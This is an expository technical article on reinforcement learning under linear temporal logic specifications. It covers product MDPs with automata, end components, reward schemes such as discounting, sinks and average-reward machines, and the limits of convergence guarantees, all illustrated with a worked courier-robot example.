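# Convergence proofs for reinforcement learning under temporal-logic specifications: what they establish about a learned policy

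## Markov decision processes, temporal logic and the product of the two

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment whose workings it does not know. It receives a numerical reward after each step and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over an unlimited stretch of time, for instance that a robot should return to its dock again and again and never enter a stairwell. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for specifying and verifying programs.

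Since about 2014, researchers have combined reinforcement learning with temporal logic. An engineer writes the task as a formula, software translates the formula into rewards, and an RL algorithm learns from those rewards. The engineer no longer has to design a reward function by hand, which is tedious and easy to get wrong. For several of these translations, researchers have also proved that the learner's policies converge to one that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. These theorems concern an infinite sequence of policies, but a training run stops after finitely many steps, so what they establish about the policy it returns depends on the details of the proof. The proofs start from a product of the environment with an automaton that tracks the formula.

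### The environment, and a courier robot

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines an MDP with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of basic propositions, such as "dock" or "hazard", that hold there. Formulas refer only to these labels.

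The courier example is an MDP with eight states: the dock, an alley, a hazard, and five corridor states c₁ to c₅. At the dock the robot has two actions, "short" and "long". In every other state its only action is to carry on.

- "Short" leads to the alley. From there the robot gets back to the dock with probability 0.999. With probability p = 0.001 it passes through the hazard first and then carries on to the dock as if nothing had happened.
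- "Long" leads through c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₅ and back to the dock, and never touches the hazard.

A short trip takes two steps (three if it goes through the hazard) and a long trip takes six.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may depend on the whole history of the run and may randomise. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A finite-memory policy also depends on the state of a small finite-state machine that it updates at every step. Fixing an action π(s) in every state s with a memoryless policy π leaves a random process without decisions, called the induced Markov chain, in which the robot moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′). The courier's chain moves between dock and alley with an occasional detour under "always short", and cycles through six states under "always long".

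A single infinite run usually has probability zero, so the probability that a run has a certain property needs a careful definition. The probability of a finite beginning of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. These probabilities determine exactly one probability measure on the infinite runs, as Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) recall in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. Every statement below about the probability of satisfying a formula uses that measure.

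### Formulas over infinite runs

LTL adds a few temporal operators to the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

- X φ, "next": φ holds at the next step.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step.
- ψ U φ, "until": φ holds at some step, and ψ holds at every step before that one.

"Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations, since F φ means "true U φ" and G φ means ¬F ¬φ. Nesting gives the operators most of their force. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, express three classic control exercises in a few symbols each: G up for a pole that must stay balanced on a cart, F goal for a car that must get to the top of a hill, and F G up for a pendulum that must swing up and from then on stay there. With the operators the other way round, G F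 dock means that at every moment a visit to the dock still lies ahead, so the robot visits the dock infinitely often. The courier's specification is

G F dock ∧ G ¬hazard,

that is, dock infinitely often and never enter the hazard.

Each infinite run either satisfies a formula or violates it. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run under that policy satisfies the formula, and the optimal value is the highest satisfaction probability that any policy attains. For the courier, "always long" has satisfaction probability 1, while "always short" has satisfaction probability 0, even though the risk on each short trip is only 0.1 per cent. The chance of making n short trips without the hazard is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.90 after 100 trips, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000, and falls to zero over an infinite run. A robot that makes k short trips and then always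 takes the long route satisfies the specification with probability 0.999ᵏ. The satisfaction probability of "always short" is 0 for any positive p, but would be 1 if p were exactly 0.

Speed does not count towards the specification either. The short route brings the robot to the dock about three times as often as the long one, but this does not make the robot more likely to satisfy the specification. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point in general terms: a policy certain to make progress every ten steps is better than one with a 50% chance of making progress at every step and a 50% chance of never making any. Reward-based learning naturally favors more frequent progress, and much of the difficulty in translating formulas into rewards comes from this mismatch.

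Formulas also differ in how much of a run an observer must see before the verdict is in. Yang and colleagues use a classification by Zohar Manna and Pnueli with seven classes, of which the three narrowest are these:

- A finitary formula comes with a horizon H such that the first H steps of a run always settle the matter. An example is a ∧ X a, "a holds now and at the next step".
- A guarantee formula is one that a run satisfies exactly when some finite beginning of the run already ensures it. An example is F a.
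- A safety formula is one that a run violates exactly when some finite beginning already ensures the violation. An example is G a.

The finitary formulas belong to both of the other two classes. The courier's specification belongs to none of the three. Its second half, G ¬hazard, is a safety formula, so one visit to the hazard proves a violation. But no finite record can prove either that the robot will keep returning to the dock or that it has stopped doing so. Yang and colleagues show that a learner that knows nothing about the transition probabilities can have a guarantee after finitely many samples if and only if the formula is finitary.

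### From the formula to an automaton

A policy that depends only on the current state cannot take into account whether the robot has ever been through the hazard. An automaton can keep track of this. It is a finite-state machine that reads the labels of the run one at a time and updates its state after each one. Because runs never end, acceptance depends on what happens infinitely often rather than on a final state. A Büchi automaton, the simplest kind, accepts a run if the automaton visits an accepting state (or, in some versions, takes an accepting transition) infinitely often. Büchi automata can express exactly the ω-regular properties, a somewhat wider class than LTL can express.

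Some formulas cannot be expressed by a deterministic Büchi automaton, although determinism, meaning exactly one successor for each state and label, would be convenient for learning. The standard example is F G a. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs in which a eventually holds forever. On an endless string of a's, it would reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. If a then failed for one step and held forever afterward, the run would still satisfy F G a, so the automaton would have to reach an accepting state again. Repeating this insertion forever produces a run that the automaton accepts even though a fails infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

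The literature handles this in two ways. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, keep the automaton deterministic but use a richer acceptance condition. Their deterministic Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (G₁, B₁), (G₂, B₂) and so on, and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. For F G a, one pair is enough, with B₁ marking that a has just failed. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton. Hahn and colleagues found that the "at least one pair" condition causes problems when rewards are introduced, because one cannot know in advance which pair to reward.

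Most later work therefore keeps the simple Büchi condition and allows a little nondeterminism. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) has two parts. The second part is deterministic and contains all the accepting states, and the automaton never leaves it after entering. In the form that Bozkurt and colleagues use, the first part is also deterministic, except that the automaton may jump to the second part without reading a label. For F G a, the first part is a single waiting state, and the jump is a guess that a will hold from now on. In the second part, the automaton stays in an accepting state as long as a holds and moves to a trap state the first time a does not hold.

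An automaton that guesses can make a policy fail even when the property is certain to hold. For example, an LDBA could be built to accept every sequence of coin tosses, but have to move to a state "heads" or a state "tails" before the first toss and enter a trap if the guess is wrong. Every sequence has an accepting path, so the property is satisfied with probability 1, but a policy that must guess before the coin lands succeeds only half the time. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, call an automaton good for MDPs if, in every MDP, the highest probability of producing an accepting path equals the highest probability of satisfying the property. Deterministic automata always meet this condition. Every ω-regular property has a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs, and established constructions produce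 suitable LDBAs from LTL formulas. An arbitrary LDBA may not be good for MDPs, and the convergence theorems rely on the unstated assumption that the one used is.

The automaton for the courier's formula needs no guess and only two modes, "ok" and "failed". It starts in "ok", moves to "failed" when it reads the label "hazard", and stays there. The transition it makes in "ok" on reading the label "dock" is accepting, so being at the dock in mode "ok" counts as accepting. If acceptance were defined on automaton states alone, the automaton would need a third mode to record that the robot was just at the dock. Hahn and colleagues use a two-state automaton of the same shape for a formula of the same form.

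### Building the product

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state, and it starts in (s₀, q₀). Bozkurt and colleagues give the transition rule in three cases:

- If a is an ordinary action, the product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′), provided that q′ is the state to which the automaton moves from q on reading L(s).
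- If a is a jump action to q′ and the automaton allows that jump from q, the product moves to (s, q′) with probability 1. The environment stands still.
- Every other transition has probability 0.

The automaton's nondeterminism thus becomes a choice for the agent. Where the automaton may jump, the product has extra actions, and the policy decides when to take them. The agent can't undo a wrong jump during a run and can make a different guess only after a reset, in the next episode. A product with a deterministic Rabin automaton has only the environment's actions.

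For the courier the rule gives the following transitions.

| From | Action | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (dock, ok) | short | (alley, ok) | 1 |
| (dock, ok) | long | (c₁, ok) | 1 |
| (alley, ok) | carry on | (dock, ok) | 0.999 |
| (alley, ok) | carry on | (hazard, ok) | 0.001 |
| (hazard, ok) | carry on | (dock, failed) | 1 |
| (c₁, ok) to (c₄, ok) | carry on | next corridor state, ok | 1 |
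| (c₅, ok) | carry on | (dock, ok) | 1 |
| (s, failed) | any | (s′, failed) | as in the environment |

The odd-looking state (hazard, ok) occurs because the automaton reads the label of the state the robot is leaving, so the mode changes one step late. Alur and colleagues avoid this by having their machines read the label of the state just entered. The choice of convention does not affect any satisfaction probability for the courier.

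The product has 16 states, twice as many as the environment. In general, the number of product states is at most the number of environment states times the number of automaton states. In the 21 test models of Hahn and colleagues, the environments had between 3 and 122 states and the automata between 1 and 25.

The product can lack useful properties that the environment has. In the courier's environment, every state is reachable from every other. Kazemi and colleagues call such an MDP communicating and point out that its product with an automaton may not be. The courier's product is not communicating, because no action leads back to mode "ok" after a single visit to the hazard. From then on, a learner that never resets would gather experience only in the failed half of the product.

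### Simulating it without the probabilities

The rule above uses P, which the learner does not know. Bozkurt and colleagues assume that it does not even know which transitions are possible. However, the learner only needs to sample from the product, not write it down.

Alur and colleagues explain why this works. They give the learner a simulator, which may be the real robot, with two functions. One resets the environment to its initial state, and the other, the step function, takes an action and returns a randomly drawn next state. A simulator of the product wraps around this one and keeps the automaton state in a variable. For an ordinary action, it calls the environment's step function, reads the label and updates the variable. For a jump, it changes only the variable. The random draw comes from the environment, and everything else depends only on the formula. Alur and colleagues call this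 kind of transformation a sampling-based reduction. In general, it requires that the new process differ from the old one only through quantities that one can compute without knowing P.

*Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) presents this arrangement as an interpreter between the learner and the environment. The interpreter tracks the automaton's state and adds the jump actions to the learner's options until the learner makes the one necessary guess. The learning algorithm then sees an ordinary MDP with somewhat larger states. The arrangement assumes that the agent observes the environment state and that the labels are correct. If a sensor misses the hazard, the automaton stays in "ok".

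### What the product preserves

A lemma that Bozkurt and colleagues state for LDBAs justifies building the product. If a memoryless policy maximises the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often in the product, it induces a finite-memory policy, with the automaton as its memory, that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula in the original MDP. To execute the policy, the robot starts the automaton in q₀, updates it at every step from the current label, and looks up the action for the current pair of MDP and automaton states. If the entry is a jump, the robot changes the automaton state and looks up again.

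Some tasks require memory, though the courier example doesn't show this because "always long" ignores the automaton. Suppose a robot stands between two stations and must visit both infinitely often. A deterministic memoryless policy in the environment always turns the same way from the middle, so the robot never reaches the other station. An automaton that records which station comes next gives the robot two states in the middle, one for each direction, so a memoryless policy on the product can alternate between the stations.

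Hahn and colleagues split the underlying result into two parts. First, for any policy on the product, the satisfaction probability in the environment is at least the probability of an accepting run in the product. It can be strictly larger. In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues, the agent jumps too early and leaves the automaton in the wrong state, but the run still satisfies the formula. Second, some deterministic memoryless policy on the product attains the optimal value exactly. Together, the two parts give slightly more than the lemma, because they also cover near-optimal policies. If a product policy comes within ε of the best acceptance probability, the policy it induces in the environment comes within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

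### End components and the reduction to reachability

The product turns any formula into the same kind of goal, which is to visit accepting states infinitely often. A further step reduces that to reaching certain states once.

The step uses end components, which are sets of state-action pairs within which an agent can stay forever, moving between all the states in the set. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) defines an end component as a set whose actions cannot lead outside it and whose states and actions form a strongly connected graph. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it.

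End components are the right tool because of two facts, which Hahn and colleagues take from Luca de Alfaro's 1998 doctoral thesis. First, an agent that has entered an end component can stay inside forever and, with probability 1, visit every state-action pair in it infinitely often. Second, whatever policy an agent follows in a finite MDP, the state-action pairs it visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1.

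An end component of the product is accepting if it contains an accepting state or transition. The best acceptance probability equals the best probability of reaching an accepting end component. An accepting run visits an accepting state or transition infinitely often, so the end component in which it settles is accepting. A policy's acceptance probability therefore cannot exceed its probability of reaching such a component. Conversely, a policy attains the best reaching probability as its acceptance probability if it reaches accepting end components with the highest possible probability and then, in each state, chooses an action that stays inside the component and has some chance of bringing it closer to an accepting state or transition. Because there are finitely many states, it then visits an accepting state or transition infinitely often with probability 1. This combined policy is memoryless,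 which is why memoryless policies suffice on the product.

Reaching an accepting end component does not guarantee that the robot satisfies the specification. If a robot on the long route could also park in c₃ indefinitely, the parking space would belong to the accepting end component, and a robot that parked there forever would violate the specification without leaving the component.

The courier's product has two maximal end components. The first consists of (dock, ok) with the action "long" and the five corridor states in mode "ok". It is accepting because it contains (dock, ok). The second consists of all eight failed states with all their actions, and it is not accepting. The pair of (dock, ok) and "short" belongs to neither, because that action risks an irreversible change of mode. The robot starts inside the accepting component, so the optimal value is 1. It keeps that value if and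 only if there is some point, while it is still in "ok", after which it never takes the short route again.

Palasamudram and colleagues conclude that reachability is the core problem for all LTL and ω-regular specifications. When the MDP is known, graph algorithms can find the end components and linear programming can find the best way of reaching the accepting ones, all in time polynomial in the size of the product. When the MDP is unknown, so are its end components, because they depend on which transitions have nonzero probability, although not on how large those probabilities are. For example, the pair of (dock, ok) and "short" would belong to the accepting component if p were 0, but not if p were 0.001. The reward schemes for temporal logic avoid the need to identify these components by rewarding accepting states directly, but they have parameters whose correct values depend on the unknown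 probabilities.

### Three kinds of claim about a learned policy

J(π) denotes the satisfaction probability of a policy π, and J* denotes the optimal value. A learning algorithm produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, one after each interaction with the environment. The literature contains three kinds of statement about how good these policies are, and they are easily confused.

Asymptotic convergence means that, with probability 1, J(πₙ) tends to J* as n goes to infinity. It is a property of the algorithm and the whole infinite sequence of policies. In the courier's product, a deterministic memoryless policy has value 1 if it takes the long route from (dock, ok) and value 0 if it takes the short one. For such policies, convergence means that the learner always picks "long" from some n onwards, but the definition puts no bound on that n.

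A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee bounds the number of samples a learner needs. Yang and colleagues require that for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1 there is a number N such that, after N sampled transitions, the learner outputs a policy whose value is at least J* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Alur and colleagues use a variant in which N bounds the number of policies in the learner's whole sequence that miss J* by more than ε. In their definition, N may depend on ε, δ and the sizes of the state space, action space and formula, but not on the transition probabilities. Some published guarantees also let N depend on p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability, which is 0.001 for the courier. These guarantees are weaker because the user must know p_min, or a lower bound on it, to calculate N.

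A verified bound applies to one given policy, however it was found. If the transition probabilities are known, one can fix the policy, form the induced Markov chain of the product, and find its bottom strongly connected components, which are sets of states that the chain never leaves after entering and in which it visits every state. The acceptance probability is then the probability of reaching a component that meets the acceptance condition. Sadigh and colleagues use this analysis to decide which of several learned candidates, one for each Rabin pair, satisfies the formula with probability 1. Hahn and colleagues used a model checker with full access to each MDP to confirm the probabilities that their learner had computed for the 21 test models. The probability was 1 for 19 of the models, and 0.5 and 0.823 for the other two. These checks are evidence about the values learned in those models.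 They do not depend on the convergence theorem in the same paper, and the theorem does not remove the need for them.

An engineer can write the policy "always long" and, without any learning, check the six-state ring it induces to verify that it satisfies the specification with probability 1. A learner that is proven to converge still has a 37 per cent chance of completing its first thousand short trips without meeting the hazard, and it would then have no data distinguishing the short route from a safe one.

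## Turning a temporal-logic specification into rewards

An RL algorithm maximises an expected return rather than a satisfaction probability. The return combines the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … of a run into one number. The usual return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The main alternative is the average reward per step over the whole infinite run. A translation from formulas into rewards preserves optimality if every policy with the highest expected return also has the highest satisfaction probability.

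Both kinds of return depend on things that are irrelevant to the specification. A discounted sum depends mostly on the early steps. With γ = 0.99, all the steps after the 500th together carry less than 1 per cent of the weight, but under the courier's specification, a visit to the hazard at step 10,000 is as bad as one at step 3. An average depends on how often rewards arrive.

### Rewards from the Rabin condition

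Sadigh and colleagues derive their rewards directly from the acceptance condition of a Rabin automaton. For each pair (Gᵢ, Bᵢ), they define a reward function that gives a positive reward in the states of Gᵢ, a penalty in the states of Bᵢ and 0 elsewhere, and they train the learner once per pair. They prove that if some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, then for at least one pair, any algorithm that maximises the discounted return finds such a policy, provided that the discount factor and the penalty are large enough.

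The penalty needed depends on the environment. Suppose the courier gets reward 1 in (dock, ok) and −w in every failed state, with γ = 0.99. "Always long" then has the higher return only if w is at least about 6.6. If the risk p on each short trip were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, w would have to be at least about 6,800. The required penalty is roughly inversely proportional to p, which the learner is not given.

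Hahn and colleagues also showed that the theorem is false, using two counterexamples. The first is a two-by-two grid in which the two cells next to the robot's starting cell are good and the cell diagonally opposite is forbidden. The robot must settle forever in one of the good cells and never enter the forbidden one. The action "rest" keeps the robot where it is, and "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability r and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − r. A robot that goes once and then rests forever satisfies the specification with probability 1.

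The Rabin automaton for this task has one pair for each good cell. Under the rewards for the first pair, only one of the good cells gives a reward. A robot that lands in the other one gets more reward by moving on, although its next move may take it into the forbidden cell. Its best chance of settling in the rewarded cell is 1/(2 − r) under the first pair and 1/(1 + r) under the second. With r = 1/2, both chances are two thirds, so training on each pair in turn yields two policies that each succeed two times out of three, even though some policy always succeeds.

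The second counterexample needs only one pair with an empty bad set, so it also applies to Büchi automata. It relies on differences in how often accepting transitions occur. Suppose one action leads with certainty into a loop where every second transition is accepting. Another leads with probability 0.6 into a loop where every transition is accepting, and otherwise into a trap. If each accepting transition gives a reward of 1, the safe action has an average reward of 0.5 and the risky one 0.6, but the safe action satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.6. In the grid world that Hahn and colleagues use, the reward-maximising strategy is the wrong one whenever a particular transition probability exceeds one half.

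### One reward for accepting states

An LDBA has a single set of accepting states, so there is no need to choose among pairs. Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate and Daniel Kroening used this property in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Alur and colleagues describe the scheme as giving the learner a fixed positive reward when it reaches an accepting state and no reward otherwise, with an ordinary discount factor.

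This does not solve the frequency problem. In the gambling example, the discounted return from the start of the loop is 1/(1 − γ²) for the safe action and 0.6/(1 − γ) for the gamble, so the gamble earns more when γ exceeds 2/3. Increasing γ makes the problem worse, because the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1.

The courier example has the opposite difficulty. "Always short" eventually enters the failed mode and earns nothing more, so its average reward is 0, while "always long" earns 1 every six steps. Discounting gives the right answer here only if γ is above about 0.99975, as calculated below, and no single discount factor is right for both examples.

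### Reaching a sink

Hahn and colleagues remove the dependence on frequency by turning the task into a reachability problem. They add a sink state t to the product and change every accepting transition so that it leads to t with probability 1 − ζ and where it led before with probability ζ. The user chooses ζ between 0 and 1, and the learner is trained to reach t.

A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1, whether they occur at every step or every hundredth step. A run with only k accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is small if ζ is close enough to 1. In the gambling example, the safe action reaches t with probability 1 and the gamble reaches it with probability 0.6, whatever the value of ζ.

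The remaining error comes from accepting transitions in runs that later fail. Suppose a memoryless policy has acceptance probability a, and let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in a bottom strongly connected component. Hahn and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching t is between a and a + (1 − ζ)f. Let d be the gap between the best and next-best acceptance probabilities among deterministic memoryless policies, and let f_max be the largest f. If (1 − ζ)f_max < d, the best policy in the modified product is also the best policy for the formula.

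For example, suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.5 and takes no accepting transitions when it fails. Another succeeds with probability 0.4 but takes 50 accepting transitions before it fails. The second reaches t with probability 0.4 + 0.6(1 − ζ⁵⁰), which is about 0.64 when ζ = 0.99, so it ranks above the first even though it succeeds less often. The first ranks higher only if ζ is above about 0.9964. The learner cannot work out this limit because d and f_max depend on transition probabilities it does not know.

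If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, however, every ζ works, because no policy with a lower acceptance probability reaches t with certainty. The courier is such a case. "Always long" reaches t with probability 1, and "always short" reaches it with probability (1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ(1 − p)), which is 0.991 for ζ = 0.9 and 0.910 for ζ = 0.99. Both values of ζ give the right order, but with ζ = 0.9 a learner has to distinguish 0.991 from 1 to find it.

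Hahn and colleagues met this difficulty in an experiment on a model with 41 states and a single decision between two chains. The first chain consists of accepting transitions but ends in a component that has none. The second leads to an accepting component through transitions that are not accepting. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for each state and action, for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. For ζ near 0, the algorithm gave both chains the same estimated value, and the resulting mixed policy had a satisfaction probability of 0.5. As they raised ζ, the algorithm chose the second chain and the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimate for the first chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

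The reward in this scheme is sparse because the learner receives nothing until it reaches t. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) describes a variant that gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition until the run reaches t. The expected total reward is then the probability of reaching t divided by 1 − ζ. The variant ranks all policies in the same order and has the same kind of threshold, but the learner gets feedback sooner.

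Neither version discounts rewards. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that, without discounting, Q-learning may converge to wrong values, for instance if all its estimates start at 1. Adding an ordinary discount factor fixes this, but the exception for specifications that some policy satisfies with probability 1 then no longer holds.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues put the discounting where it does least harm. Their scheme uses one discount factor, γ_B, in accepting states and another, γ, in all others:

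- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B, and the discount on everything that follows is γ_B.
- In any other state, the reward is 0, and the discount is γ.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discounts of all the states before it. If γ were 1, a run with b visits to accepting states would have the return 1 − γ_B^b. This is the probability of reaching the sink in the scheme of Hahn and colleagues, with γ_B in place of ζ, so the two-discount scheme is in effect a discounted version of theirs.

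The user chooses γ_B as a function of γ so that both approach 1, but γ approaches it much faster. Formally, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) must tend to 0 as γ tends to 1, which holds if 1 − γ_B = √(1 − γ). Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the expected return for every memoryless policy and every state tends to the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often.

The proof treats successful and failing runs separately. Consider an accepting state to which the policy keeps returning, and let n be the expected number of other states that the run passes through between two visits. The value of that state is at least

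(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ) ≥ 1/(1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) − n(1 − γ)).

Under the condition on the two discount factors, the right-hand side tends to 1 for any fixed n, so the frequency of visits does not affect the limit. A successful run reaches such a state after a finite expected time, and discounting over that time also becomes negligible. A failing run ends in a component without accepting states. If it gets there after m steps on average, its expected return is at most 1 − γ_B^m, which tends to 0.

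The argument depends on this condition. If γ_B were equal to γ, the value of "always long" in the courier example would be (1 − γ)/(1 − γ⁶). As γ approaches 1, this tends to 1/6, the fraction of time the robot spends at the dock, rather than to 1, the probability that the policy satisfies the specification.

A learner has to use a fixed γ, so the limit alone is not enough. But a finite product has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a smallest positive difference between their satisfaction probabilities. Once every expected return differs from the corresponding probability by less than half that amount, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that this holds for every γ above some threshold γ′, but they give no way to compute γ′ without the transition probabilities.

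### The courier under two discount factors

The courier's product has one accepting state that matters, (dock, ok), and one decision. Let v be the value of that state. A short trip passes through one non-accepting state, the alley, and returns to (dock, ok) with probability 1 − p. If the robot meets the hazard, it never earns anything again. A long trip passes through five non-accepting states and always returns. The values of the two policies therefore satisfy

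v_short = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γ (1 − p) v_short and v_long = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γ⁵ v_long,

which gives

v_short = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ(1 − p)) and v_long = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ⁵).

"Always long" has the higher value exactly when γ⁵ > γ(1 − p), that is, when γ⁴ > 1 − p. With p = 0.001, γ must exceed about 0.99975. The table shows the values for 1 − γ_B = √(1 − γ).

| γ | γ_B | Value of "always short" | Value of "always long" | Policy with the higher return |
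|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.694 | short |
| 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.942 | 0.867 | short |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.902 | 0.953 | long |
| 0.99999 | 0.997 | 0.758 | 0.984 | long |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.995 | long |

Even with the seemingly cautious setting γ = 0.999, a learner that converges to exact estimates ends up with the policy "always short". This policy is optimal for the rewards the learner was given, but it satisfies the specification with probability 0, and more training cannot raise that probability.

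The threshold does not depend on γ_B. It is the same for the single reward of Hasanbeig and colleagues, and for the sink once the learner discounts by γ at every step. In each scheme, the four extra steps of the long route multiply its value by γ⁴, and the risk of the short route multiplies its value by 1 − p. If the long route were n steps longer, γ would have to exceed roughly 1 − p/n. The threshold therefore moves closer to 1 as the hazard becomes rarer or the detour longer.

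The values in the table are also poor estimates of satisfaction probabilities. "Always short" still has a value of 0.758 at γ = 0.99999, although its satisfaction probability is 0. The robot visits the dock 1,000 times on average before it fails, so the value comes near 0 only if 1 − γ_B is far below 0.001. As γ rises, the learner picks the right policy long before its values are accurate. The proof that γ′ exists is therefore conservative, because it requires nearly accurate values, which for the courier means a γ of about 0.999999.

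In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues set γ = 0.99999 and γ_B = 0.99. One task was a grid world in which the robot slips sideways with probability 0.2. The most direct route to a safe cell had a 0.2 risk of passing through an unsafe one, and after 100,000 episodes the learned policy avoided that route. With the same γ, the courier would learn the long route only if p were above 0.00004, or one short trip in 25,000, and a risk of 0.2 is far above that threshold.

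### What discounted rewards cannot do

Alur and colleagues proved that no reward function can avoid the threshold if the MDP itself stays fixed. They consider translations that may use the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities. For one MDP structure with four states, every such translation of "eventually reach the goal" into discounted rewards fails for some choice of probabilities.

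The proof compares two actions. The first leads straight to the goal, and the second leads to a waiting state. If the agent can never leave that state, any correct reward must favour the first action by some margin. The proof then changes the probabilities slightly, so that the first action has a tiny chance of failing and the agent has a tiny chance at each step of moving from the waiting state to the goal. Now only the second action reaches the goal with probability 1. But the agent usually waits so long that discounting makes any later rewards negligible. The expected returns therefore hardly change, and the first action still earns more.

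The result covers rewards that depend on the whole history of the run, and the proof also works for safety specifications. The result leaves open whether a translation could succeed if it also changed the MDP, as adding the sink does. The two-discount scheme counts as a translation of this kind, because Alur and colleagues show how to rewrite it with a single discount factor and an extra sink. In the known translations of this kind, the right parameter depends on the transition probabilities.

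Even if a translation preserves optimality, a learner has at best a policy with a nearly optimal return after finite training. The translation should therefore also ensure that a nearly optimal return implies a nearly optimal satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues call a reduction with this property robust. In the courier example, at γ = 0.9998, just above the threshold, the long route has a value of 0.935 and the short one 0.923, so a policy within 0.02 of the best return may have a satisfaction probability of 0.

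Alur and colleagues prove that no robust reduction from safety specifications to discounted rewards exists if each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the original. Discounted returns change little when the transition probabilities change little, whereas satisfaction probabilities can jump. For example, one action might keep a robot safe with certainty while another destroys it with certainty. If both probabilities shift by a tiny amount, repeating the first action eventually destroys the robot, while the second action has a tiny chance of leaving it safe forever. The second action is then optimal, although it is worthless in the original MDP. Under a robust reduction, each policy would earn nearly the same return in both MDPs, yet the reduction would have to yield a good policy for each, and no policy is good for both.

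### Average rewards with memory

Average rewards are not discounted over time, so this argument does not rule them out. Alur and colleagues translate reachability and safety specifications into average rewards without any unknown parameter. For "infinitely often b", they studied reward machines, which are finite-state machines that issue rewards as they read a run. They found that in any reward machine that reads only the labels, a run in which b occurs rarely but forever can earn less than a run in which b occurs often. A policy that produces frequent b's but sometimes fails can then earn more than one that produces rare b's and never fails. Whether a machine that also reads the states could do better remained an open problem.

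Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. They first show that the reward needs some memory. For example, a car might be required to visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that makes the visit and then idles has the same average reward as a car that idles from the start, because one detour does not change an average over infinitely many steps. Memory is necessary even if the designer knows every transition probability.

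Le and colleagues' construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The designer can then find the accepting end components of the product. Rewarding the agent for every step inside one would also reward a robot that parks there forever. Le and colleagues therefore choose accepting end components with exactly one action in each state. An agent that follows these actions forever visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step as long as the agent follows them, and 0 for every step once the agent deviates.

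For the courier, the chosen component is the ring of (dock, ok) and the five corridor states, with the action "long". The robot receives a reward of 1 at every step on the ring, not only at the dock, so the short route no longer benefits from reaching the dock more often. Taking the short route ends the rewards. The average reward is 1 for "always long" and 0 for "always short", which equals each policy's probability of satisfying the specification.

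If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records those that have occurred in the run and works out the components from this record. A new transition gives an agent that had deviated another chance. After one short round trip, the dock and the alley appear to form an accepting component, and the machine may reward the robot for short trips. The first visit to the hazard corrects the record and leaves the robot in the failed mode, where it receives no reward. Under "always short", that visit happens with probability 1, and the rewards before it contribute nothing to the infinite average.

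Le and colleagues prove that this translation preserves optimality for every ω-regular specification and every choice of transition probabilities. Under the translation, a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. This is consistent with the theorem on robust reductions because that theorem concerns target rewards that are insensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, whereas average rewards are as sensitive to such errors as the specifications themselves.

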